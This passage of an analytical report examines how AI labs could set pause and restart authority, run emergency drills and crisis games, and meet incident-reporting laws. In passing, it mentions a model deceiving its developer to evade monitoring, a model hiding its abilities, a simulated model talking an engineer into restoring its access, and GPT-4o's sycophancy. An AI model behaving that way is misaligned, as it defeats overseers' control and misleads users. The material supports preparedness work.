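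Restarting is different. By then the danger has stopped growing and there is usually time to think, so more people can take part. The person who ordered the pause may be too invested in having been right, and the project's manager in getting back on schedule, so neither should decide alone. No study has tested decision rights at an AI lab, but a reasonable set might look like this:

| Action | Who can order it alone | Who must agree before it resumes |
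|---|---|---|
| Freeze one agent or job | Anyone on duty | The on-call lead and someone outside the project |
| Cut a model's internet access | The on-call safety or security lead | Both of those leads, with a written explanation |
| Pause a major training run | The head of safety, security or research | The chief executive, after a written safety review, with the board informed |

Staff won't use their authority to pause a job if they expect to suffer for a false alarm. The lab should write down that nobody will be penalised for a pause made in good faith, and executives should thank the first person who orders a needless one. Anthropic has a related protection for staff who report possible breaches of its scaling policy. In early 2026 the company expanded the ways to report them and let employees ask informally whether something might be a breach. Being able to ask informally would also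 help someone who has paused a job and wonders whether they overreacted.

OpenAI's restarts in August 2026 are the best public example of resuming work in stages. OpenAI first restored a more limited and secure way for models to run code, then reviewed the paused workloads one by one. Some resumed under the new controls, while others needed further changes. While its largest planned run was on hold, the company used smaller runs to study the models' behaviour and test the safeguards. Resuming in small steps limited the damage that a mistake about one workload could do, and each step produced evidence for the next.

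A lab could write its restart conditions at the same time as its triggers, before anyone has a stake in a particular run. The people deciding whether to restart should have to state what happened, what has changed since, and what would make them stop again. Sometimes nobody will find out what happened. The decision makers can then apply the formula again, with C as the cost of another day's pause and p revised to reflect what the investigation has ruled out.

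Every pause also needs a review deadline. If the deadline passes without a decision, the pause should continue and the question should go to the next person up. If the pause expired instead, anyone who wanted to resume the run would only have to wait.

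## Exercises for whole organisations and what they change

A lab with excellent rules about who may stop a model may still discover during an emergency that the on-call lead's permissions have expired and nobody has the board chair's phone number. Emergency services, hospitals and governments look for such problems by simulating crises that involve the whole organisation. These exercises are good at finding weaknesses but much less effective at getting them fixed, and several recent disasters followed exercises that had exposed the same failings.

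### Talking through a response and carrying it out

In a tabletop exercise, people talk through their response to a scenario with a facilitator. In an operations-based exercise, they carry out the response with real tools and procedures. *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020), the exercise manual of the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), divides operations-based exercises into drills, functional exercises and full-scale exercises. The examples in the last two columns are for a lab.

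| Type | What people do | A weakness it could reveal | A weakness it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop | Discuss their decisions | Two executives each think they decide whether to tell the government | The command that stops a model doesn't work |
| Drill | Carry out one task | The on-call lead can't cut a model's internet access | The lead cuts it but tells nobody |
| Functional | Run the response from their usual posts, while organisers simulate the outside world | A warning takes three hours to reach someone who can act on it | A step that people only pretended to take, such as moving a training run |
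| Full-scale | Carry out the whole response, often with other organisations | Government testers can't log in to the secure environment | Problems that appear only after several days |

In a tabletop exercise, someone can say "We would cut its access" and everyone can agree without anyone having to do it. But a tabletop is cheap, executives will attend, and it can cover three weeks of decisions in an afternoon. It also suits disagreements about policy, which drills can't settle.

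England's health service requires hospitals to use both kinds. They must test their communications every six months, hold a tabletop exercise every year, and run a live exercise and a command-post exercise every three years. In *Benefits of low-fidelity simulations like Emergo Train System (ETS)*, Ratwatte, Skryabina and colleagues (2025) reviewed studies of simulations in which hospital staff move symbols for patients around on boards. Staff got many of the same learning benefits as from full-scale exercises, at much lower cost.

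### From an objective to an improvement plan

Organisers following the HSEEP manual start by setting objectives, which should be specific, measurable and limited in time. In the manual's example, the staff of an imaginary city must issue a public alert within 15 minutes of hearing of a chemical spill. A lab might require the on-call lead to cut a model's internet access within ten minutes of an alert, and someone outside the project to confirm that access has been cut.

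The scenario comes after the objectives, because its purpose is to make people attempt them. Many organisers write the scenario first. In *Technology-Enhanced Tabletop Exercises for Cybersecurity Education* (2026), Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues drew lessons from 25 exercises with 743 trainees, mostly students. When designers relied on intuition, their exercises tended to cover topics that interested them rather than the gaps in trainees' skills. AI researchers would probably enjoy writing a scenario about a model that outwits the whole company, even if the company needs to test something more basic, such as whether its phone list works.

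Organisers then write a timeline of injects, pieces of new information that they give to participants during the exercise. For each one, they note when it arrives, who appears to have sent it, who receives it, what they expect that person to do and which objective it tests. They also prepare spare injects in case participants don't respond as expected. For example, if nobody at a lab thinks of calling the security team, a security engineer could ring to ask why a server is behaving oddly. The call lets organisers see how the two teams work together, but they should record that participants needed the prompt.

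During the exercise, some staff play outsiders, such as a journalist or a regulator. Evaluators record what people do against a list of critical tasks. Afterwards they compare what happened with what the plans called for, and keep asking why until they reach a cause that someone can fix. For example, the lead might have cut the model's access 40 minutes late because a permission had expired, and it might have expired because nobody is responsible for renewing permissions.

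The last product is an improvement plan, a list of corrective actions that each have an owner and a deadline. The organisation should track every action until it is complete and check that it worked. The manual's own example of a corrective action is weak by that standard. In it, several organisations were confused about who does what in a chemical spill, so the city will hold a seminar on their roles. Officials could hold the seminar, mark the action complete and be just as confused at the next spill. A better action would be to agree on the roles in writing and then run the same part of the exercise again.

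### What researchers have measured

Researchers can seldom tell whether an exercise will improve an organisation's response to a real emergency. *A Conceptual Framework to Measure Systems' Performance during Emergency Preparedness Exercises* explains that large emergencies are too rare for much statistical testing. Researchers therefore mostly ask participants what they thought, which measures only satisfaction. For instance, after pandemic tabletop exercises in the Cook Islands and Mongolia, more than 85% of participants agreed that they were better prepared for a future emergency, according to *Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic*.

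In a 2017 review of 86 studies of health emergency exercises, Skryabina, Reedy and colleagues found that participants usually felt better prepared and understood their own and their partners' roles better. Organisations also found gaps in their plans. Only a few studies looked at long-term effects on people's work or on real emergencies, so it was unclear whether any of the gains lasted.

Newer research has done little to change this. A 2025 review by Chambers, Khan and colleagues, *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, found only 15 studies with lessons about how to run exercises for public health agencies. Most covered tabletop exercises, and ten each evaluated a single exercise. Only six reported their methods in enough detail to meet more than half of the reviewers' quality criteria.

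The advice in these studies is therefore mostly the opinion of people who have run exercises, but much of it is sensible. Organisers should choose one main aim, because an exercise meant to both teach people and grade them may do neither well. They should ask for specific decisions, such as "should schools be closed at this point?" A lab could ask "do we let staff use this model tonight?", which is harder to answer vaguely than "how would you respond?" Organisers should also work out who needs to take part. When an organisation is missing, participants tend to guess what it can do, and are often wrong. At a lab, they might assume that a cloud provider could shut down a cluster in minutes.

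Some people are afraid of making mistakes in front of their superiors, so one of the studies recommends seating participants in small groups of similar rank that later report to each other. Another warns that separate groups may lack the people they need to answer the questions.

### Manchester's hospitals

The best test of such exercises so far was unplanned. On 22 May 2017 a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena, and 116 others needed hospital treatment. Two months earlier, health staff in the city had taken part in two exercises for this kind of attack. Exercise Elsa was a tabletop for 108 people, mainly commanders. A week later, in Exercise Socrates, ambulance and hospital staff handled 187 simulated casualties in real time, using a new plan that set in advance how many patients each hospital would take.

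*The role of emergency preparedness exercises* (Skryabina, Betts and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 86 health workers, nearly all of whom had responded to the bombing. The 36 who had taken part in a recent exercise rated their training more highly than the other 50 did (d ≈ 0.7), but this was the only clear difference among 18 comparisons. The two groups gave similar ratings to their own performance and to their organisation's command and communication, and about nine in ten in each group said their role had been clear.

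Of the people who attended Socrates, 86% said it had made a difference to how they responded, compared with 38% of those who attended Elsa. This fits the idea that people learn more by carrying out a response. But the comparison is weak evidence, because only 13 people in the survey had attended Elsa, and eight of them had also attended Socrates.

Nobody measured how quickly or how well the two groups treated patients, so this isn't "strong objective evidence" that the exercises improved the response, although the paper's abstract calls it that. The lack of a difference doesn't show that the exercises failed either, because people who had taken part in them worked alongside people who hadn't. Some of those without the training said they were glad to have a colleague who knew what to do.

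The interviews with 21 staff are more convincing than the ratings because staff described particular changes. Socrates had exposed a problem with blood supplies, and staff fixed it before the attack. One consultant learned to keep operating theatres free for head injuries, and said this changed which patients went to theatre first that night. The plan for distributing casualties was still a draft, but managers decided to use it because it had worked in the exercise. This meant ambulance controllers didn't have to ring round hospitals to find out which had room.

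These were small repairs, and the people who made them had found the problem themselves, had the authority to fix it and did so within weeks. Staff also stressed how fresh the exercise was in their minds. One said they had panicked for a couple of minutes until they found their action card, and wondered whether they would have done as well six months later.

### What predicts success in an exercise

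Exercises run on computers give researchers better evidence than opinions. Borchers, Švábenský and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises*, studied 23 teams, mostly students, in the Czech Republic and Estonia. Each team played an incident response group for about 90 minutes, answering emails from simulated colleagues and using simplified security tools. The software recorded which tasks each team completed.

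Borchers and colleagues classified the kind of thinking each task called for, from recalling a fact to making a judgement or drafting a document. They then identified the most demanding kind of thinking in the team's emails about that task. Teams were more likely to succeed when the thinking in their emails matched what the task called for. Each step of mismatch multiplied the odds of success by 0.65, so one step would lower an 80% chance of completing a task to about 72%.

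This effect is weak, as the kind of thinking and the mismatch together explained only about 4% of the variation in results. The measure is also rough, because Borchers and colleagues counted the fifth of tasks that had no emails as the worst mismatch, although many were simple jobs, such as blocking an address, that needed none. A statistical model that used the full text of the messages and the activity logs did much better. Given one completed task and one missed task, it picked out the completed one about 80% of the time. Neither analysis can show that better messages cause success, since a strong team may both write well and finish its tasks.

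An evaluator at a lab could still use the idea. If a team has to decide whether to warn a government, and after an hour its members have only exchanged status updates, the team probably needs help.

### Hurricane Pam, Winchester Accord and Cygnus

In July 2004, officials from federal, state and local agencies spent several days in Baton Rouge planning for Hurricane Pam, an imaginary storm that flooded New Orleans and killed more than 60,000 people. The planners expected about 100,000 residents to have no transport of their own. Hurricane Katrina struck 13 months later and killed well over a thousand people, many of them in the flooded city.

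The US Senate's inquiry, *Hurricane Katrina: A Nation Still Unprepared* (2006), called the Pam exercise a warning and found that officials had not finished the plans that came out of it. FEMA had postponed follow-up workshops for lack of money. A few months before Katrina, Louisiana had made its transport department responsible for finding evacuation vehicles, but the department's head admitted to investigators that it had made no arrangements. Some of the medical planning from the exercise did help during the real flood.

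The second case, also from Manchester, is Winchester Accord, an exercise held in May 2016, a year before the Arena bombing. The city's emergency services rehearsed their response to a terrorist attack on a shopping centre. Greater Manchester Police relied on a single force duty officer to run the first stage of the response. During the exercise that officer had too much to do, and communication with the fire and ambulance services broke down.

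The same thing happened on the night of the bombing. The duty officer declared a suspected marauding attack 16 minutes after the explosion but did not tell the other two services. Fire crews took more than two hours to reach the Arena, partly because of their own commanders' decisions. Sir John Saunders, the retired judge who led the public inquiry, reported in 2022 that one victim would probably have survived with better care. He criticised the police because they knew the duty officer could be overwhelmed and did not fix the problem.

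In October 2016, about 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, which simulated a severe influenza pandemic in the UK. The official report concluded that the country's preparedness was "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". One concern was that social care might not cope if hospitals discharged patients early to free up beds. By June 2020, several months into the Covid-19 pandemic, the government had completed only eight of the report's 22 recommendations.

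The first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, published in 2024 by its chair, Baroness Hallett, examined the delay. The government had moved many of the responsible officials to prepare for a possible no-deal exit from the European Union. Some of the work still proved useful, because officials drew on a draft law for an influenza pandemic when they wrote the emergency Coronavirus Act. But Hallett also found a deeper fault that completing all 22 recommendations would not have fixed. British planners had prepared for influenza and for coping with a pandemic's effects, and had given little thought to stopping the spread through mass testing, contact tracing or lockdowns.

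### Why nobody acted on the lessons

People noticed the problem in all of these cases. Fixing it was harder, partly because the people who found a weakness often couldn't repair it themselves. Emergency planners in Baton Rouge, for example, had no buses, whereas Manchester's hospital staff could change how they supplied blood without asking anyone outside the hospital. At a lab, a safety team may discover in an exercise that it can't pause a training run without the help of the infrastructure team, whose engineers are busy with the next launch.

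Repairs also compete with work that has a deadline. Britain had a date for leaving the European Union but couldn't know when, or whether, a pandemic would come. A lab always has another model to release, so it will keep putting off the improvement plan unless the repairs have a deadline that someone enforces.

The job can also feel finished once the report is written, and nobody may check whether the corrective actions are carried out. In 2020 the US Government Accountability Office found that FEMA had completed reviews after only 29% of disasters from 2017 to 2019 and had no formal way of tracking corrective actions, according to HSToday's *FEMA Needs to Close Gaps in National Emergency Management*. FEMA had advised others in its own manual to track them. The government has since set up a tracking system, but Legis1 reports that congressional researchers still saw gaps in 2026 in how the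 government captures lessons from its national exercises.

The public can't check either, because the results of those exercises are not published, as the Congressional Research Service's *National Level Exercises* (2024) notes. The British government also kept the Cygnus report private until a newspaper obtained it during the pandemic. Some of this secrecy is justified, for governments and labs alike, because a list of weaknesses is useful to an attacker. A lab could still tell its board how many weaknesses it found, how many it has repaired and how old the oldest one is.

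Some lessons are harder because they call the plan itself into question. Skryabina and colleagues distinguish single-loop learning, in which an organisation fixes a particular fault, from double-loop learning, in which it also re-examines the assumptions behind its policies. Speeding up blood deliveries is single-loop learning, while asking whether Britain should try to stop a pandemic would have been double-loop learning. A lab's exercise may show that the safety review takes 30 hours when the plan allows 24. The obvious fix is to speed up the review, but someone should also ask whether staff need access to the model on the second day at all.

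### Exercises that a regulator grades

Federal rules make lessons much harder to ignore at American nuclear power stations. The government tightened its rules on emergency planning after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Operators of large reactors must stage a major exercise every two years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) assesses the plant's staff, and FEMA assesses the surrounding state and local authorities.

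If FEMA finds a failing serious enough to cast doubt on whether the authorities could protect the public, they normally have 120 days to fix it and show that it is fixed. The NRC must also consider shutting down the reactor if it finds that emergency preparedness no longer gives reasonable assurance of safety and the problems remain four months later.

The NRC also scores how often staff classify a simulated emergency, notify the authorities and recommend protective measures correctly and on time. Operators that score below 90% over two years get closer supervision. Inspectors also judge the operator's own review of the exercise, so an operator can be faulted for missing its staff's mistakes. This gives the operator a reason to be honest that participants in most exercises lack.

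Grading exercises also causes problems. Plant staff learned to expect that an exercise would end with a large release of radiation, and could start preparing for one before the evidence justified it. In 2011 the NRC began to require more varied scenarios, including some with no release. In 2003 a review for New York State, led by the former FEMA director James Lee Witt, criticised the plans for the Indian Point plant for being written more to comply with regulations than to protect people. No American reactor has had an accident on the scale of Three Mile Island since 1979, so nobody knows how well plants with high scores would handle a real one.

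A lab could copy the strongest parts without waiting for a regulator. Its board's safety committee, or an outside auditor, could set the pass mark before an exercise and delay the next model's release until the lab has fixed any critical failure and passed a retest. However, the lab could waive these rules because it made them itself, whereas a nuclear plant operator can't waive the NRC's.

### Plans as reassurance

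The sociologist Lee Clarke makes a more basic criticism in *Mission Improbable* (1999), arguing that organisations often write plans for disasters they have no real idea how to handle. He argues that these "fantasy documents" serve mainly to persuade the public, regulators and sometimes the planners themselves that someone is in control. His examples include the US Postal Service's plan for delivering mail after a nuclear war and the oil industry's plan for a large spill in Alaska. The Alaska plan assumed that crews could recover far more oil from the sea than anyone had managed before, but they recovered very little when the Exxon Valdez ran aground in 1989.

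Clarke also wrote about evacuation plans for a nuclear plant on Long Island, so he would not accept that having a regulator is enough. An exercise can be part of the fantasy too. If organisers choose an easy scenario, warn everyone a month ahead and report that it went well, they learn nothing, but the document they produce is more persuasive.

Some kinds of exercise are hard to fake. An executive can't talk their way through an unannounced drill at 3 a.m., because the log records whether and when the model lost internet access. A public or audited list of corrective actions makes it obvious if the same weakness turns up three years running. If a lab's exercises never find anything wrong, it should suspect that they aren't testing it properly.

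Staff who mistake an unannounced drill for a real emergency might shut down a system that customers depend on. They might also ignore a real alert because they think it is a drill. The HSEEP manual tells organisers to mark exercise messages clearly and to have a way of halting the exercise if a real emergency begins. A lab can keep the timing secret but use a test agent and tell the on-call lead that it is a drill as soon as the alert arrives. This loses some realism, but the lab still learns whether the lead answers the phone and whether the controls work.

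That reply covers only part of Clarke's argument. Drills can prove that a lab is able to stop a model in ten minutes and reach its chief executive in twenty, but not that its leaders would correctly judge an ability nobody has seen before. Clarke thought planning was most likely to be fantasy for this kind of unprecedented event. A lab that has passed its drills can truthfully tell a government how quickly it can stop a model and reach its chief executive, but it shouldn't say that it is ready for a capability jump.

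## What AI labs have rehearsed and what AI crisis games show

OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised in writing to practise for emergencies, but outsiders know very little about what either has practised. In the company survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, reported a full live drill in the past year. Researchers outside the labs have run dozens of games about AI crises. The games can reveal that leaders disagree about when to pause, or that nobody knows whom to call. No one has yet tested whether players make better decisions afterwards.

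### The early promises

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) told the Safety Advisory Group to call for safety drills and recommended at least one a year. The drills were meant to build "muscle memory" and to work out good default responses to foreseeable emergencies. OpenAI also wanted to test whether those responses would hold up under the pressures of its business and culture. That is a demanding aim, because staff who know a plan well may still drop it when it delays a launch.

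The promise was fairly weak. The yearly minimum was only a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership had the final say on drills, though the board could overrule their decisions. The advisory group's members were also due to rotate every year. A member who served one term might have taken part in one drill, and unused skills fade considerably within a year.

The same document set up a fast track for risks that develop quickly. The team that tested models for dangerous abilities could ask the advisory group to handle a report urgently, and the group's chair would work with company leaders on an immediate response. Leaders could also act without the group, so it couldn't delay a pause or a hasty decision to carry on. The fast track had no deadlines, so only a drill could have shown how fast it was. For example, organisers could send a worrying report late on a Friday and time how long it takes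 to reach someone who can stop the model.

Anthropic named the emergencies it would prepare for. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) promised internal procedures for three kinds of incident:

- a model reaches a capability threshold, and the company has to pause training
- a security incident involves a model's weights
- someone finds a severe weakness in a released model, and the company may have to restrict access to it

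Anthropic said it would run readiness exercises, but not how often or who would take part. It also promised to warn staff that training might have to pause. Such a warning takes almost no effort and could prevent an argument later, since a team that has planned for a possible pause is less likely to treat it as an attack on its project.

### What the newer policies contain

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The governance sections of the April version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), and the July version don't commit the company to running exercises. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework describes how the company responds to incidents but doesn't mention drills.

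| Document | Preparation for emergencies | Drills or exercises |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | A fast track for urgent risks | At least yearly, as a recommendation |
| OpenAI governance framework, 2026 | A response plan, response teams and investigations of causes | Not mentioned |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Procedures for three kinds of incident | Promised, with no frequency |
| Anthropic governance section, July 2026 | Staff reporting channels and compliance reviews | Not mentioned |

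The companies may still be practising. OpenAI uses its governance framework alongside the Preparedness Framework, so a gap in one document doesn't show that the company dropped the promise. Anthropic has kept its scaling policy focused on its most central measures and deals with legal requirements elsewhere. When it published its separate Frontier Compliance Framework, Anthropic said the document covers how it responds to safety incidents. A lab may also hold regular drills without telling anyone, or fail to hold the drills it promised.

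Still, if a company drops its public promise to run exercises, an outside reviewer has no commitment to check. Both versions of Anthropic's policy provide for such a reviewer to assess, about once a year, whether the company has kept its main procedural commitments. If those commitments include exercises, the reviewer can ask for dates and attendance lists to confirm that the exercises took place, without revealing the scenarios.

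The rewrite also made one of the three emergencies harder to rehearse. Under the 2025 policy, staff could practise a pause with a clear condition: a new model had become too capable for the security protecting it. In the July 2026 version, Anthropic's commitments to delay development depend partly on its competitors. For instance, Anthropic will delay a highly capable model as needed to contain catastrophic risk if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It acknowledges that it often won't know enough to tell whether such a condition applies. In a realistic exercise, staff would therefore have to argue about what competitors are doing, which could easily take up all the time available.

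Anthropic did add something close to a debrief. Its regular risk reports must discuss past decisions to let staff use certain powerful models, including how the company made each decision and whether it still looks reasonable given what the company has learned since. Under OpenAI's framework, the company investigates the root cause of an incident but holds a retrospective only "if needed". Debriefs are among the better-supported methods for improving performance, so a lab should hold one by default after every serious incident, including those that turn out to be false alarms.

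Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it had fully implemented version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework, to the extent required by the policy and the risks it had detected. But the institute's expert reviewers found it unclear which body inside the company can halt a release independently of its executives. This is a serious gap for anyone planning a drill, because participants can't practise a decision if they don't know who makes it, though an exercise would at least force the company to settle the question.

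### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework that includes how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. They must report these incidents to the state within 15 days, as Anthropic noted when it endorsed the bill. The deadline for life-threatening incidents is 24 hours.

The law counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents:

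- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- death or injury after someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission
- death or injury because a developer has lost control of a model
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe

The fourth kind can apply even if nobody is hurt. A model that tricked a monitor during ordinary work inside the company could qualify, but deception in a test designed to elicit it does not count. A duty officer may not be able to tell at first which of these has happened. Developers must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months, so regulators may learn about a capability jump even if nothing has gone wrong.

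Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice have 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The limits are shorter for infrastructure and cybersecurity incidents. Each deadline runs from when the company learns that its model was involved. The company must then update the authorities at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

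Unlike the rules for American nuclear plants, neither California's law nor the EU code sets a minimum number of drills. AI developers have to describe their response and report what happened, but they don't have to demonstrate the response to an inspector.

The reporting rules are still a good subject for practice. OpenAI's staff first judge whether an event counts as a safety incident and how severe it is, then investigate it and work out whether the law requires a report. To find disagreements before a real incident, a lab could give its lawyers and safety staff the same ambiguous log and ask them separately whether a 24-hour deadline has begun.

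### What outsiders can check

The Future of Life Institute sent its survey to nine companies in April 2026, and five replied. One question asked which parts of an emergency response they had in place:

- they had tested returning a model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours
- they had tested quickly restricting what a model can do, such as browsing the web
- they had held at least one full live drill or simulation in the past 12 months
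- they had a written plan with a trigger, a named incident commander and a round-the-clock duty roster
- they had 24-hour contacts in the relevant government agencies

Z.ai ticked all five boxes. The Future of Life Institute says that, for its 2025 index, Z.ai had also reported a live drill. OpenAI ticked none and described its arrangements in its own words, listing formal plans with thresholds for escalating an incident, named response leads, on-call staff in several departments, and playbooks. Anthropic also ticked none and referred the institute to its policies. The published results show no answer to this question from Google DeepMind or Meta.

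These answers are a poor basis for ranking the companies. A cautious legal department may prefer writing a description to ticking a box, while another company may tick the box after a very modest exercise. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't independently verify what companies tell it. Z.ai also told the institute that it had no published safety framework and hadn't commissioned independent tests before releasing its model, so outsiders can't tell what its drill was supposed to achieve.

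OpenAI did give evidence that it can withdraw a model in practice. In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, made it flatter users and agree with them too readily, so OpenAI restored the previous version. The full rollback took about 24 hours, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), partly because staff were trying not to cause new faults. That is twice the limit in the survey question. OpenAI may have become faster since then, and might move more quickly if lives were at risk. But a timed withdrawal is better evidence than a claim that the company can act rapidly, and other labs could publish similar figures without helping attackers.

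The institute's overall grades are a weak guide to how well companies are prepared for emergencies. A panel of seven experts assessed companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including privacy, whistleblowing and military work, and each expert chose how to weight the indicators. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Z.ai ranked below all three, although it was the only company to claim a full set of emergency measures.

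More relevant here, the panel concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally as they approached certain danger levels. Reviewers called this a "moving goalpost". The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, two months before OpenAI halted some training and restricted work on Astra, so the index doesn't reflect that decision. A company that weakens its promise to pause may still pause, but outsiders will find it harder to predict whether it will.

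### Planning for the day after

Maria Curi's Axios article *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (October 2026) is the most detailed account so far of what AI executives rehearse. It reports that top executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies were privately working through what might happen after an AI catastrophe. They thought the most likely event was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, power or water. Many people in the industry told Axios they expected a major event within six to 12 months.

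The planning was mainly political. Executives expected the public to turn against AI and its leaders, and Democrats in Congress to move quickly to restrict it. They concentrated on educating members of Congress to influence the laws politicians would propose afterwards. OpenAI confirmed that it holds exercises in which "teams discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios", but said it doesn't regard the scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

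OpenAI's description fits a tabletop exercise. The company didn't say how often it holds such exercises, whether the chief executive attends or what it has changed as a result. Outsiders can't infer anything from Anthropic's refusal to comment, since companies often decline to discuss security planning.

Rehearsing the political aftermath has some value. If a model causes a blackout, executives will have to explain themselves to frightened officials, and they will do it better if they have practised. Some of the same conversations would follow a capability jump that harmed nobody. But these scenarios start after the harm has occurred, so a lab that rehearses only the aftermath gets no practice at deciding, from a few odd test results, whether to keep a model running.

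Axios relied largely on unnamed insiders and could report only what they chose to describe. Companies may hold technical drills that nobody mentioned, perhaps because engineers testing a shutdown command make a less interesting story than executives preparing for a revolt.

In June 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency brought together more than 50 AI experts from government and industry, including OpenAI and Microsoft staff, to talk through a hypothetical security incident involving an AI system. It held a second exercise that September with about 150 participants, and in January 2025 it published a playbook for how companies and the government should share information about such incidents. Many exercises don't lead to a usable document that quickly. But these exercises focused mainly on attacks on AI systems, so they would help a lab more if its model were stolen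 than if it became unexpectedly powerful.

### Games about AI crises

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a strategy game about the future of AI. Players act as governments and AI companies, choosing which abilities to develop, which policies to adopt and whether to cooperate. Facilitators decide what happens as a result.

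Some patterns recurred over the four years of games. Races between the teams made the world less stable, and the companies' interests often clashed with those of governments. Players reached international agreements but had trouble making them last. Weak cybersecurity and unexpected crises could change the course of a game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues based these findings on what facilitators noticed and remembered, so the findings are closer to experienced observers' impressions than to experimental results.

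RAND, an American research organisation, has run a series called "The Day After AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. RAND borrowed the name from exercises it developed in the 1990s, in which officials dealt with an imagined future crisis and then returned to the present to discuss how they could prepare for it.

In RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (2025), players act as senior American officials after a huge cyberattack. They don't know at first whether a hostile country, a criminal group or an AI acting on its own is responsible, and their preferred response depends heavily on which it is. Officials can threaten a foreign government, for example, but threats are useless against a rogue program. Lab leaders could learn from the game even though it doesn't put players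 in their role. One of the first things officials would want from them is an honest estimate of whether their model was involved, so the lab should decide in advance who can give that estimate and how quickly.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses games to explore how very rapid AI progress might unfold. Players take roles such as the leaders of an AI company and of the American and Chinese governments, and someone plays the AI systems. The group said that about 25 tabletop exercises informed *AI 2027* (2025), its scenario in which AI research speeds up until machines far exceed human ability. Because a person plays the AI, the other players have to deal with something that can pursue its own aims and respond to their plans, which a written inject can't do.

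The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, held exercises in 2025 about an incident at a lab. In the first hours after a capability jump, a lab's staff would face decisions closer to those in such an incident than to those in an international rivalry.

### What a game can reveal

Players can discover real gaps in their lab's preparations even when the scenario is far-fetched. For example, leaders playing a game in which a model may have learned to hide its abilities might find that nobody present can authorise a call to a government agency.

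A game can also reveal disagreements that a written policy hides. Before any discussion, organisers could ask each leader to write down what probability that a model had escaped would lead them to pause a major training run. If the head of safety writes 5% and the chief executive writes 50%, they don't share a threshold, regardless of the written policy. They could then spend an hour finding out whether they disagree about the harm, how much a pause would set the lab back or what competitors would do. It is important to collect the numbers privately, because junior staff are likely to adjust their answers after hearing the chief executive's.

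Conclusions about how events would turn out are much less reliable, because designers partly build them into the game. Imagine a game with three rounds in which the facilitator uses a 30% chance of catastrophe whenever the teams are still racing at the end of a round. If the race continues throughout, the chance that the game ends in catastrophe is

1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%

With a 10% chance in each round, it falls to

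1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%

Over 43 such games, the first designer would see about 28 catastrophes and the second about 12, even if the players behaved identically. Running more games would make either figure more precise but no more accurate. Few facilitators use a fixed number like this, but their beliefs about AI have much the same effect when they judge what would happen next.

Crisis games can also lead to circular reasoning. The AI Futures Project used games to help write *AI 2027*, and has since run games that start from that scenario. If events in these later games unfold much as the scenario describes, that isn't independent support for it. A lab can guard against this by having two facilitators who disagree about AI risk each run the same situation, and trusting the lessons that come out of both games.

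Millennium Challenge, a 2002 US military war game that cost about $250 million, is a famous example of organisers protecting their assumptions. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the enemy side. He sent orders by motorcycle courier so that American forces couldn't intercept them, then attacked with missiles and small boats and sank 16 American ships in the simulation. The organisers refloated the ships and restricted what he could do next, and he gave up his role in protest. They had some reason to restart, since thousands of troops were waiting to carry out other parts of the exercise, but the surprise attack was arguably the most valuable lesson so far.

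Something similar could easily happen in a lab's exercise. If a player acting as the model persuades an engineer to restore its internet access in the first ten minutes, the facilitator may be tempted to disallow the move because the scenario is meant to run for another two hours. It would be better to record what happened, debrief the engineer and restart from an earlier point.

### Whether players decide better later

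Enjoyment and a change of opinion are easy to measure, but neither shows that someone would handle a real emergency well. A player might come away more worried about AI and still freeze or delay a pause when an actual alert arrives. A game might even do harm, because someone who has played through a takeover by a deceptive model may expect the next odd log entry to be the start of one, much as the crew of the Vincennes expected an attack. Pausing is also easier in a game than at work, because no customers complain and no competitor pulls ahead, so players may overestimate how readily they would pause in a real emergency.

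Researchers could test this with methods they already use in medicine. They could randomly assign half of a group to play a game now and the other half to play it later. In between, everyone would handle a simulated incident different from the one in the game, and observers who didn't know who had played would score their decisions. The observers might record how long each person took to stop the model, whether they opened the original log, and whether they reported their doubts to a superior.

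The main obstacle is finding enough participants. A study comparing two groups would need about 64 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect (d = 0.5). No lab has 128 people who decide whether to pause a flagship model, but several labs together could supply that many duty officers, safety leads and managers. The labs would need to agree on a common scoring sheet and let an outside researcher see the results.

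## When incentives, not stress, decide the outcome

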